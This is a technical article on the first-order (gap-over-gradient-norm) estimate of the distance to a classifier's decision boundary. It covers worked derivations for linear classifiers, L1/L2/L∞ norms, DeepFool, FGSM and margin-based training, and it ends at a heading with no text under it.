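# First-order approximation of distance to a classifier's decision boundary

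## What the estimate measures and why it is needed

The first-order approximation of distance to a decision boundary estimates how much an input must change before a classifier assigns it to a different class. It divides the difference between two class scores by the fastest rate at which that difference can shrink as the input changes. Researchers use it mostly on neural networks that classify images, because the exact distance takes a lot of computation to find for such networks, while the formula uses only the scores and gradients at a single point. Interest in the quantity grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies after changes too small for a person to notice.

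A classifier here is a function that takes an input vector x (for an image, its pixel values) and returns one score for each class. The score for class k, written z_k(x), is that class's logit, the raw number that the network produces before the softmax function converts scores into probabilities. Take a toy classifier with two input values, x₁ and x₂, and two classes, A and B, whose logits are

z_A(x) = x₁² + x₂ and z_B(x) = −x₂.

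At the input (1, 1), the logits are 2 and −1. The predicted class, c, is the class with the highest logit, so the prediction at (1, 1) is A.

The logit gap g_k(x) = z_c(x) − z_k(x) is the predicted class's logit minus that of a rival class k. In the toy classifier, the gap between A and B is x₁² + 2x₂, which equals 3 at (1, 1). The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two or more classes tie for the highest score. Here it is the curve x₂ = −x₁²/2, which passes through (0, 0). With three or more classes, an input where two classes tie is on the boundary only if no other class scores higher.

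The gradient ∇g_k(x) is the vector of the gap's partial derivatives with respect to the input values, and it points in the direction that increases the gap fastest. At (1, 1) it is (2, 2), so the quickest way to close the gap is to lower both input values by the same amount.

Measuring the size of a change δ requires a norm. The L_p norm raises each entry's absolute value to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, L2 is Euclidean length, and L∞, the limit as p grows, is the largest absolute change. For δ = (−1, −1), the L1, L2 and L∞ norms are 2, about 1.41 and 1. The choice of norm affects what counts as a "small" change. An L∞ limit allows slight changes to every pixel, whereas minimizing L1 favours changes to a few pixels, sometimes only one.

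### The smallest change that alters the prediction

The true distance from x to the decision boundary is the solution of a constrained minimization:

minimize ‖δ‖_p subject to z_k(x + δ) ≥ z_c(x + δ) for at least one class k ≠ c.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) poses essentially this problem with the L2 norm and calls its solution the robustness of the classifier at x. For the toy classifier at (1, 1), the answer is about 1.23. No shorter perturbation changes the prediction from A, and at least one perturbation of that length reaches the boundary. This is a worst-case figure for one input, and it does not show whether A was the right answer or how often random noise of the same size would change the prediction. To compare whole classifiers, *DeepFool* divides each input's distance by the length of the input and averages the results over a test set.

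For a deep network, this minimization has no general closed-form solution. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) describes it as typically non-convex and therefore intractable. A set is convex if it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. When the inputs that satisfy the constraint form a convex set, any solution that small adjustments cannot improve is the best one overall. But the inputs that a network assigns to another class need not form a convex set.

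The toy classifier already has this problem on its other side. At (0, −3) it predicts B. The two nearest boundary points are (2, −2) and (−2, −2), each about 2.24 away, and the prediction at their midpoint, (0, −2), is still B. Moving straight up from (0, −3) reaches the boundary at (0, 0), after 3 units. A drawing would show that this is not the shortest distance when there are two input values, but when there are thousands, a search that has found one nearby stretch of boundary cannot easily rule out a nearer one in another direction.

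For networks built from ReLUs, units that output max(0, t) for an incoming value t, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input satisfies one set of linear constraints while the network's outputs satisfy another: a proposed answer is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time in every case. Distance questions have this form. Asking whether a rival class k scores at least as high as class c at some input within L∞ distance ε of x restricts the input to a box and puts one linear condition on the outputs. Repeating the question for each rival class and for different values of ε would determine the true distance.

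Their proof translates a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each satisfied if at least one of three true-or-false literals is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

The output y is 1 if any literal is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network outputs the sum of the clause outputs, and the constraint requires this sum to equal the number of clauses. An input that meets the constraint satisfies the formula, so a fast general method for the network question would also solve 3-SAT quickly. This result concerns the worst case over all networks and constraints, and particular questions about particular trained networks can be much easier.

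The practical difficulty is that each ReLU has two possible states, since it either passes its value through or outputs zero. Fixing the state of every unit leaves a linear problem that standard solvers handle well, but n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft with 300 ReLUs each, which gives up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. The solver proved several properties of these networks because it splits into cases only when necessary. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that the worst case is still exponential.

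Even an approximate search can be slow. Szegedy and colleagues, who drew attention to adversarial examples in 2013, looked for small perturbations by solving a series of optimization problems. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed that method on a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found that it took more than 50 seconds per image on a 2015 laptop. This makes it poorly suited to a training loop that has to process tens of thousands of images many times.

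### The one-step estimate and its two neighbours

The one-step estimate replaces the search with a division. For each rival class, divide the logit gap by the norm of the gap's gradient, then keep the smallest result:

one-step estimate = min over k ≠ c of g_k(x) / ‖∇g_k(x)‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm in the denominator, L_q, is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. For L2, the two are the same. The numerator is how far the gap has to fall, and the denominator is the most it can fall per unit of movement, judging by the slope at x, so their ratio estimates the distance to the boundary. At (1, 1) in the toy classifier, the gap is 3 and the gradient's L2 norm is √8, or about 2.83, so the estimate is about 1.06. The estimate is exact when the gap falls at a constant rate, as it does in a linear classifier.

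The minimum over classes is necessary because the class with the second-highest score may not be the nearest in input space. A class with a score gap of 2 and a gradient norm of 1 is an estimated 2 units away, while one with a gap of 3 and a gradient norm of 6 is only an estimated 0.5 units away. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, show that under a linear approximation of the network, the smallest of these per-class perturbations is the smallest that changes the prediction. Finding it requires a gradient for each class, which Huang and colleagues say takes K times as much computation as differentiating a single training loss, where K is the number of classes.

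Two other quantities often go by the same names ("margin", "distance to the boundary", "minimal perturbation"), and papers do not always make clear which one they computed. The gradient-line distance keeps the straight line that the gradient at x points out but runs the network along it, recording where the line first crosses the boundary. The DeepFool distance comes from repeating the linearization: take the step that the formula suggests, recompute scores and gradients at the new point, step again, and continue until the predicted class changes. The distance is then the norm of the total displacement. The toy classifier separates them, in L2:

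| Quantity | From (1, 1) | From (0, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| True distance | 1.23 | 2.24 |
| One-step estimate | 1.06 | 3.00 |
| Gradient-line distance | 1.41 | 3.00 |
| DeepFool distance, without its final small overshoot | 1.30 | 3.00 |

From (1, 1), the gradient line runs diagonally down to (0, 0). DeepFool starts along the same line, but its first step stops at (0.25, 0.25), where the gap is still about 0.56. The gradient there is (0.5, 2), so the next step goes down much more steeply and lands close to a part of the boundary that is nearer to (1, 1) than (0, 0) is.

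When either of these procedures succeeds, it ends at a point where the prediction changes, so its result cannot be below the true distance. The one-step estimate can be wrong in either direction: it is too low from (1, 1) and too high from (0, −3). The right-hand column also shows that agreement among the three methods is weak evidence of accuracy. From (0, −3), the gradient points along the vertical axis at every step, so all three methods follow it and miss the closer points on either side. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their own algorithm is greedy and not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, although they believe the perturbations it finds in practice are close to minimal.

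### Where the formula came from

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (February 2015) treated adversarial perturbations as the smallest ones that change a classifier's label. The ratio of gap to gradient followed that November in two papers. *DeepFool* derived it for linear classifiers with any number of classes and used it as the repeated step of an algorithm for deep networks. Huang and colleagues derived it for a general norm, but applied it to softmax outputs, whereas later work mostly uses logits. On a network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they found that perturbations in the direction the formula gives lowered accuracy slightly more than equally long ones along the gradient of the loss. They still trained with the loss gradient because it took K times less computation for K classes.

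In 2017, two papers used parts of the formula to train classifiers. *Margin maximization for robust classification using deep learning* (Matyasko and Chau, 2017) proposed an objective that enlarges a deep network's geometric margin, extending the idea behind the support vector machine, which separates classes with the widest possible gap. Hein and Andriushchenko turned the ratio into a guarantee by replacing the gradient norm at x with the largest gradient norm anywhere in a ball around x. For continuously differentiable classifiers, the resulting ratio, capped at the ball's radius, never exceeds the true distance. That largest norm is much harder to compute than a gradient at one point, and they derived explicit bounds on it only for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer. For training, they used a penalty that is easier to compute, based on the squared differences between class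 gradients at the training points.

By 2018 other researchers had built large-margin losses on the same linearization and tried them on networks as large as those for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, wrote the estimate in the form given above, with logits and a minimum over classes, and credited it to *DeepFool*. They then showed that, in L2, it is at least

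(smallest logit gap) / (√2 ‖J(x)‖_F),

where J(x) is the matrix of all the logits' gradients and ‖J(x)‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This was their argument for penalizing that norm during an extra phase of training. The inequality is a lower bound on the estimate, however, and not on the true distance, so the case for the penalty rests on their experiments as much as on the algebra.

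Attacks use the formula to choose the direction and length of a step. *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic* (Matyasko and Chau, 2018) adapts it to go past the boundary and reach a chosen level of confidence in the wrong class. Training losses encourage a large ratio, and regularizers reduce its denominator. Some of this work addresses generalization as well as attacks. *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (2019) enlarges margins to improve performance on unseen data, and researchers have used margins measured on the training set to predict the drop from training to test accuracy.

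## Linear classifiers, where the formula is exact

A linear classifier computes each logit as z_k(x) = w_k · x + b_k, where w_k is the weight vector of class k, b_k is its bias, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The gap between two logits has the same form, so its gradient is the same at every input. The gap falls at a constant rate along any straight line towards the boundary, and dividing it by the gradient's norm gives the true distance. Lengths below are L2 lengths, but a similar argument works for other norms with a different denominator.

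### Two classes

A linear classifier with two classes can be described by a single function, f(x) = w · x + b, which is the first class's logit minus the second's. The classifier predicts the first class where f is positive and the second where f is negative. The decision boundary, where f(x) = 0, is a line when there are two input values. In general it is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space.

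Suppose that a perturbation δ takes x to the boundary. Then w · (x + δ) + b = 0, which rearranges to w · δ = −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of w · δ is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

|f(x)| = |w · δ| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖δ‖₂, and therefore ‖δ‖₂ ≥ |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

No shorter perturbation reaches the boundary, and therefore none crosses it, since a straight path to the other side has to meet the boundary.

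It remains to find a perturbation of exactly this length. The two sides of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality are equal only when the vectors are parallel, so δ must be a multiple of w. Only one multiple satisfies w · δ = −f(x):

δ* = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂².

The step from x to the hyperplane has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, which matches the lower bound. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe this step as the orthogonal projection of x onto the hyperplane. It meets the boundary at a right angle, at what is usually called the foot point.

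For example, let f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and start from (2, 1). At that point f is 5, and the norm of (3, 4) is also 5, so the distance to the boundary is 1. The perturbation is −5 × (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.6, −0.8), which leads to (1.4, 0.2), where f is 4.2 + 0.8 − 5 = 0. Reaching the boundary by changing x₂ alone would take 1.25 units, and by changing x₁ alone about 1.67. Moving in the direction (4, −3), parallel to the boundary, would never change the prediction.

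*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) states that a perturbation δ changes a correct prediction to a wrong one if and only if its component in the direction of δ* is longer than the distance to the boundary. The part of δ orthogonal to δ* has no effect, so random noise is much less effective than a chosen perturbation. In n dimensions, the root-mean-square component of a random unit vector along any fixed direction is 1/√n. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a random perturbation typically has to be about 28 times as long as δ* to cross the boundary, and half of all random directions lead away from it.

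The perturbation δ* only produces a tie. *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Three Types of Adversarial Perturbations* (Su, Li and Cui, 2022) adds a small positive ε to |f(x)| in the formula to move the input just past the boundary. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, there is no shortest perturbation that strictly changes the prediction, which is one reason to define the true distance by a tie.

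Su and colleagues used the formula on linear support vector machines (SVMs). One SVM separated zeros from ones in MNIST. On a laptop, training it took 1.37 seconds and computing a perturbation took about half a millisecond. The average perturbation had length 1.74, about 20% of the average image's length of 8.79. For an SVM that separated dogs from trucks in CIFAR-10, the average perturbation had length 0.13, about 0.4% of the average image's length of 30.45. Su and colleagues connect the less visible perturbations to the larger number of input values in CIFAR-10 images. But the two classifiers also differ in their tasks and training sets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension.

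Because the gradient is constant, δ* also points the same way for every input on the same side of the boundary. A single perturbation of length ξ in that direction changes the prediction for exactly those inputs on that side whose distance is less than ξ. The share of predictions that change as ξ increases therefore gives the distribution of distances on that side. When Su and colleagues added one perturbation of length 3 to all the 0s and 1s in the test set, 53.66% of the predictions changed. The perturbation moved the 0s further from the boundary, and 53.66% is the share of 1s in that test set, so practically every 1 was within 3 units of the boundary.

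Limits on the input can make the formula inexact even for a linear classifier. Pixel values usually have to stay between 0 and 1, and δ* may push some of them outside this range. Chan's *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks* (2020) clips such values to the nearest limit, but the clipped perturbation can stop short of the boundary. The distance to the boundary among valid images may be larger than the formula's value, but never smaller.

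### More than two classes

With more than two classes, the score gap between the predicted class c and each other class k is g_k(x) = (w_c − w_k) · x + (b_c − b_k), which is zero on a hyperplane. The classifier predicts c where g_k(x) ≥ 0 for every k. Each of these conditions holds on one side of a hyperplane, so the inputs that meet all of them form a polyhedron, a convex region with flat faces. To change the prediction, a perturbation must move x to a face of this region.

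By the two-class argument, the distance from x to the hyperplane for rival k is

d_k = g_k(x) / ‖w_c − w_k‖₂.

The true distance is the minimum of the d_k. Any perturbation that makes the score of a rival k equal to that of c has length at least d_k, and so at least d_l, where l is the rival with the smallest d_k. Projecting onto the hyperplane for l makes the scores of l and c equal with a perturbation of length exactly d_l. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state this result without a proof. If a rival has the same weight vector as c, the difference between their scores is constant, so that rival is excluded from the minimum.

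One thing still needs checking. At the foot point, c and l have equal logits, but a third class j might have a higher logit than both, in which case the foot point would not be on the decision boundary. Suppose that this happened. The gap g_j is positive or zero at x and would be negative at the foot point. Since it changes at a constant rate along the path, it would have to reach zero before the end. The path would then meet the hyperplane for j at less than d_l from x, which contradicts the choice of l as the nearest rival. Cauchy–Schwarz also shows how much of the gap over j must remain at the foot point:

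g_j(x + δ*) ≥ ‖w_c − w_j‖₂ (d_j − d_l) ≥ 0.

The closed form requires that the attacker accept any other class. The attacker then needs to satisfy only one of several linear conditions, and can solve for each separately and keep the shortest perturbation. Chan also covers targeted attacks, which must make one particular class t score at least as high as every other class. These attacks must satisfy all the conditions together, and the nearest input that does so may lie where several hyperplanes meet. The ratio d_t is then only a lower bound on the length of the perturbation.

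### An example with four classes

Suppose that a linear classifier predicts class A at (2, 1), with these gaps over its rivals:

g_B(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, g_C(x) = 5x₁ − 4.5 and g_D(x) = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂.

The gap over B is the function f from the two-class example, so the projection onto its hyperplane is again (−0.6, −0.8).

| Rival | Gap at (2, 1) | Gap gradient | Gradient norm | Distance | Gap after adding (−0.6, −0.8) |
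|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | (3, 4) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 5.5 | (5, 0) | 5 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| D | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The boundary between A and B is the nearest, so the true distance is 1. After the perturbation, A and B have equal scores, while the scores of C and D are still lower by 2.5 and 1.

D is the runner-up by logit, but it is the farthest of the three because its gap, though the smallest, closes slowly as the input moves. This classifier never predicts D, so an attack aimed at the runner-up cannot succeed. D scores higher than A only where 3x₁ + 4x₂ is negative, and B scores higher than D at every such input. At D's own foot point, (0.8, −0.6), A and D are tied, but B is ahead of both by 5.

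In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) prove the same point for linear classifiers in general and use the ratio of gap to gradient norm to choose targets for attacks on deep networks. AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, directs its targeted attacks at the nine rival classes with the highest logits. MALT calculates the ratio for the top 100 classes by logit and targets the nine with the smallest ratios.

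On five ImageNet classifiers with defences against attack, MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, and on a few more. In two of the extra cases, the successful target class ranked only 18th and 52nd by logit. The gain was small, lowering accuracy under attack by a further 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points. AutoAttack had already found nearly all the vulnerable images using high-logit targets and its other methods. The formula can also be less accurate for MALT than for measuring distance, because MALT only needs the nearest classes to rank near the top.

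### The margin of a support vector machine

Multiplying every weight and bias by 10 makes every gap ten times as large but leaves the predictions unchanged. In the example, the gap over B and its gradient norm would both become 50, so the distance would still be 1. A logit gap is therefore a poor measure of distance unless it is divided by the gradient norm.

Let y be +1 or −1 according to an input's true class. In the SVM literature, y f(x) is the functional margin and y f(x) / ‖w‖₂ is the geometric margin. The geometric margin equals the true distance to the boundary when the prediction is correct, and the negative of that distance when it is wrong.

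Training an SVM on two classes that a hyperplane can separate means choosing the hyperplane whose nearest training point is as far away as possible. As Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, explain, the free choice of scale makes this problem ambiguous, so SVMs fix the scale by requiring |f(x)| ≥ 1 at every training point. The points where |f(x)| is exactly 1 are the support vectors. Putting 1 in the numerator of the distance formula gives

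margin = 1 / ‖w‖₂,

so the widest margin comes from the smallest weight vector that satisfies the constraints. When no hyperplane separates the classes, SVM training allows some points to violate the constraints at a cost. Some training points may then be closer to the boundary than 1 / ‖w‖₂, although the formula still gives the exact distance for each of them.

Terminology and constant factors vary between papers. *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures* (2018) quotes a margin of 2 / ‖w_u − w_v‖₂ between classes u and v, which counts the space on both sides of the boundary. In its own multiclass analysis, it uses "distance to the decision boundary" to mean the smallest difference between scores, without normalization. In the four-class example, that difference would be 2, for class D, and multiplying the weights and biases by ten would raise it to 20.

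The multiclass SVMs that Su and colleagues study have no biases, so the distance to the hyperplane for rival k is ‖x‖₂ cos α_k, where α_k is the angle between x and w_c − w_k. Halving an image's brightness therefore halves its distance to the boundary, and all classes tie on a black image. The distance cannot exceed ‖x‖₂, however well the model is trained. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses the projection formula to show that biases can raise this limit by at most the maximum over k of |b_c − b_k| / ‖w_c − w_k‖₂.

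Elsayed and colleagues extended wide margins to deep networks with a loss that penalizes training inputs whose estimated distance to the boundary is below a chosen target. They tested it on MNIST after giving 80% of the training images a wrong label at random. The L2 version, which enforced margins at the input and the hidden layers, reached 96.4% test accuracy, against 93.9% for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Networks with a margin at the input alone did worse than this version, so the result supports large margins in general more than it supports margins in input space specifically.

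### Replacing the weights with a gradient

A deep network has no single weight vector w_c − w_k that describes a logit gap everywhere. It does have a gradient at x, and for a small enough perturbation the gap is close to its first-order Taylor expansion:

g_k(x + δ) ≈ g_k(x) + ∇g_k(x) · δ.

Setting the right-hand side to zero gives ∇g_k(x) · δ = −g_k(x). This is the equation from the two-class derivation with the gradient in place of w, so the shortest δ is −g_k(x) ∇g_k(x) / ‖∇g_k(x)‖₂², with length g_k(x) / ‖∇g_k(x)‖₂. The one-step estimate is the smallest of these lengths over the rival classes.

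The estimate is the exact distance to the boundary of a linear classifier that has the same gaps and gradients as the network at x. For two classes, Chan gives this classifier's weight vector as ∇g(x) and its bias as g(x) − ∇g(x) · x. For the toy classifier with gap x₁² + 2x₂, the gradient at (1, 1) is (2, 2) and the bias is 3 − 4 = −1. The linear classifier therefore has the gap 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, and its boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5. The one-step estimate of 1.06 is the exact distance from (1, 1) to this line, while the distance to the real, curved boundary is 1.23.

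The substitution adds the assumption that the gradient stays constant all the way to the boundary. The estimate is exact if the gradient of every gap is constant at all inputs within the estimated distance of x. A constant gradient along only the path that the formula suggests is not enough, since another direction might become steeper further out and reach the boundary sooner. A linear classifier always meets the condition. A ReLU network, which is piecewise linear, meets it when one piece contains all inputs within that distance.

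## Adapting the formula to L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations

Measuring perturbations in a different norm changes both the denominator of the one-step estimate and the step that reaches the boundary. The L2 derivation for linear classifiers relied on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Hölder's inequality extends it to every p from 1 to infinity: for any two vectors a and b,

|a · b| ≤ ‖a‖_q ‖b‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

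With 1/∞ taken as 0, p = 1 pairs with q = ∞, and p = ∞ pairs with q = 1.

### The smallest step in any norm

Let g be the logit gap at x and w its gradient, and suppose that the gap is linear. A perturbation δ closes the gap when w · δ = −g. By Hölder's inequality, |g| = |w · δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, and therefore

‖δ‖_p ≥ |g| / ‖w‖_q.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, complete the proof with a step that has exactly this length. For every p above 1, including infinity, the change to input value i is

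δ_i = −g sign(w_i) |w_i|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^q.

This step closes the gap because Σ w_i δ_i = −g Σ|w_i|^q / ‖w‖_q^q = −g.

For a finite p, the length of the step follows from (q − 1)p = q. Summing |δ_i|^p over i gives |g|^p ‖w‖_q^q / ‖w‖_q^(pq), and the p-th root is |g| / ‖w‖_q. When p = ∞, q is 1 and |w_i|^(q−1) is 1 wherever w_i is not zero. Each of those input values changes by |g| / ‖w‖₁, which is also the L∞ length of the step.

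For p = 1, the exponent q − 1 is infinite, so this case needs a separate argument. Let j be the coordinate where |w_j| is largest. Changing that coordinate alone by −g / w_j brings the linear approximation of g to zero, and the L1 norm of this change is |g| / ‖w‖_∞, as required.

Elsayed and colleagues derive the same result from the definition of a dual norm. The dual of L_p, applied to w, is the largest value of w · v among all vectors v whose L_p norm is at most 1. It is in the denominator because it is the fastest rate at which the gap can change per unit of L_p length. The closed form is older than the work on adversarial examples. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* credits it to a 1997 result by Melachrinoudis on projecting a point onto a hyperplane.

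| Norm of the perturbation | Norm of the gradient | Smallest step | Threat it models |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | L∞, the largest absolute entry | Changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient entry | Large changes to a few input values |
| L2 | L2, Euclidean length | Runs along the gradient, so each change is proportional to a gradient entry | Changes spread over many values, but larger where the gradient is larger |
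| L∞ | L1, the sum of absolute entries | Changes every coordinate by the same amount, with signs opposite to the gradient's | Slight changes to every input value |

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) describes the distance as the radius at which a growing L_p ball around x first touches the hyperplane. In two dimensions, the L1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes through x. It usually touches the hyperplane at a corner, where only one coordinate has changed. The L∞ ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, and at its corners both coordinates have changed by the same amount.

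If an edge of the ball is parallel to the boundary, the whole edge touches it at once and the smallest step is not unique. Under L1, this happens when several gradient entries tie for the largest absolute value. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) notes that any weighted average of the tied one-coordinate steps is then equally short. Under L∞, it happens when a gradient entry is zero, because that coordinate can move by any amount up to the common step size without changing the gap or the step's length.

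### DeepFool's general update

DeepFool needs a step for whichever norm it is minimizing. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give

r = |g_k| · |w′|^(q−1) ⊙ sign(w′) / ‖w′‖_q^q, with q = p / (p − 1),

where k is the rival with the smallest |g_k| / ‖w′_k‖_q, w′ is that rival's gradient, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. They subtract in the opposite order, so w′ is the gradient of z_k − z_c, which is −∇g_k. Their formula therefore has no minus sign. The product w′ · r is |g_k|, so in the linearized classifier the rival gains exactly as much as it needs to tie. For p = 2, r becomes the orthogonal projection.

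Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the update works for 1 ≤ p < ∞. This range is wrong at both ends. The expression for q divides by zero at p = 1, while the formula does work at p = ∞, where q tends to 1, and they later use it for that case.

As p approaches 1, the step approaches the one-coordinate L1 step. For the gradient (3, 4) and p = 1.1, q is 11, so the two changes are in the ratio 3¹⁰ to 4¹⁰ and the first coordinate moves about 6% as far as the second. At p = 1.01, the ratio is about 3 × 10⁻¹³. A program should still treat L1 as a separate case and look for the largest gradient entry, because powers with such large exponents can easily overflow or round to zero.

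### The four-class example in three norms

For the linear classifier with four classes, dividing each gap at (2, 1) by the appropriate gradient norm gives these distances:

| Rival | Gap | Gradient | L1 distance | L2 distance | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | (3, 4) | 1.25 | 1 | 0.71 |
| C | 5.5 | (5, 0) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| D | 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.5 | 2 | 1.43 |

B is the nearest rival under L2 and L∞, but C is nearest under L1. The gradient for C has only one nonzero entry, so its three norms are all 5 and the distance is 1.1 in each column. The gradient for B has two entries of similar size. An L∞ perturbation can change both coordinates by the full amount, for a combined rate of 7, while the best L1 perturbation changes only the coordinate with the larger entry, for a rate of 4.

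The smallest L∞ step is (−0.71, −0.71), which reaches a tie between A and B at about (1.29, 0.29). The smallest L1 step is (−1.1, 0), which reaches a tie between A and C at (0.9, 1). The gaps over B and D at that point are still 1.7 and 1.34. The earlier argument that no third class can overtake both tied classes still applies, because it depends only on each gap changing at a constant rate along the path. A program that picks the nearest rival with L2 and then computes the L1 distance for that rival alone would return 1.25 instead of 1.1.

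### How the values scale with dimension

Suppose that all n entries of a gap's gradient have the same absolute value a. The gradient's L1, L2 and L∞ norms are then na, √n a and a, so the distances are

g / a in L1, g / (√n a) in L2 and g / (na) in L∞.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n is 3,072 and √n is about 55.4. If all entries of the gradient have the same magnitude, the L2 distance is about 55.4 times the L∞ distance, and the L1 distance is 3,072 times the L∞ distance. If the gradient has only one nonzero entry, the distance is the same in all three norms. Real gradients fall between these extremes, so converting a distance from one norm to another requires the gradient.

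Images with the same L∞ distance to the boundary can have high or low robustness in L1 and L2. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses an L1 radius of 12 and cites 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞ as standard. Take an image whose L∞ distance is exactly 8/255, or about 0.031. If the gradient entries are equal in size, the L2 distance is 1.74 and the L1 distance is 96, both far above the usual radii. If the gradient has only one nonzero entry, both distances are 0.031, well below those radii.

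For a two-class linear classifier, Risse and colleagues prove that an input's distances to the boundary in any two L_p norms differ by a factor that is the same for every input. This factor is the ratio of the corresponding dual norms of the weight vector. In the two-class example with weights (3, 4), every input's L∞ distance is 5/7 of its L2 distance. Changing the norm therefore doesn't change which inputs are nearest to that classifier's boundary. But another classifier can have a different factor, so a comparison of two classifiers' distances may depend on the norm.

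Training a network for robustness in one norm does not guarantee an advantage in that norm. Risse and colleagues used attacks to approximate distances for two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained against L2 perturbations and the other trained to enlarge L1 and L∞ margins together. The L2-trained network was more robust at an L∞ radius of 2/255 but less robust at an L2 radius of 0.1. Elsayed and colleagues found a closer match between training norm and robustness on MNIST, where the network trained with L∞ margins resisted L∞ attacks better than those trained with L1 or L2 margins. On CIFAR-10, their L1 and L∞ networks both did well against L∞ attacks.

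A perturbation radius can be compared with the distances between images of different classes. Among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, Risse and colleagues found that the smallest such distance was 0.27 in L∞, 3.61 in L2 and 130.77 in L1. The usual radii are about 12%, 14% and 9% of these distances, so their relative sizes are similar even though the L1 radius is nearly 400 times the L∞ radius. The distances also depend on the dataset. The smallest L∞ distance between classes is 0.88 for MNIST but 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. An L∞ radius of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable target for MNIST, but no classifier could label all the traffic signs correctly and also be robust at that radius.

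### The fast gradient sign method and DeepFool's L∞ results

The L∞ step resembles the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014. FGSM adds ε sign(∇L(x)) to the input, where L is the training loss and ε is a size that the user chooses. Both methods change every input value by the same amount, but they set the signs and the size differently.

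For cross-entropy loss and a correctly classified input, the loss gradient is a weighted sum of the gap gradients:

∇L(x) = −Σ P_k ∇g_k(x), summed over the rivals k,

where P_k is the softmax probability of class k. With two classes, the sum has one term, so FGSM uses exactly the same signs as the L∞ step. With more classes, the weights favour rivals with high logits, which are not always the nearest. In the four-class example, D receives about 93% of the total weight although it is the farthest rival. This does no harm there, because all the gradient entries are positive or zero and both methods lower both coordinates.

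If the gradient for D in the example were (−0.6, 0.8) and all the gaps stayed the same, FGSM would raise the first coordinate instead of lowering it. It would need ε = 1.43 to change the prediction, twice the true L∞ distance of 0.71.

The size differs because FGSM uses a preset budget, while the distance formula calculates the size needed to close the gap. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) proves that a perturbation with L_p norm ε can lower a linear score by at most ε times the dual norm of the weights. In the original example, an L∞ budget of 0.5 can therefore reduce the gap over B by at most 3.5, from 5 to 1.5, so the attack fails. A budget of 1 succeeds but is 40% larger than necessary.

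Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared FGSM with the L∞ version of DeepFool on four networks. For each image, they divided the L∞ norm of the perturbation by the image's largest pixel value, and then averaged over the test set:

| Network | Dataset | DeepFool | FGSM | FGSM ÷ DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.10 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 3.0 |
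| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 1.9 |

DeepFool's perturbations were roughly two to three times smaller than FGSM's, partly because of how the experiment set ε. FGSM used one value for the whole dataset, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of the images, whereas DeepFool found a separate size for each image. A single ε large enough for images far from the boundary is too large for the rest. If the distances followed an exponential distribution, for example, the value that covers 90% of images would be 2.3 times the average, even if both methods moved every image in the same direction. The table is good evidence that DeepFool estimates average distance more tightly than FGSM with a fixed ε, but it does not show how much of the improvement comes from the choice of direction or from repeating the linearization.

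### Staying inside the pixel range

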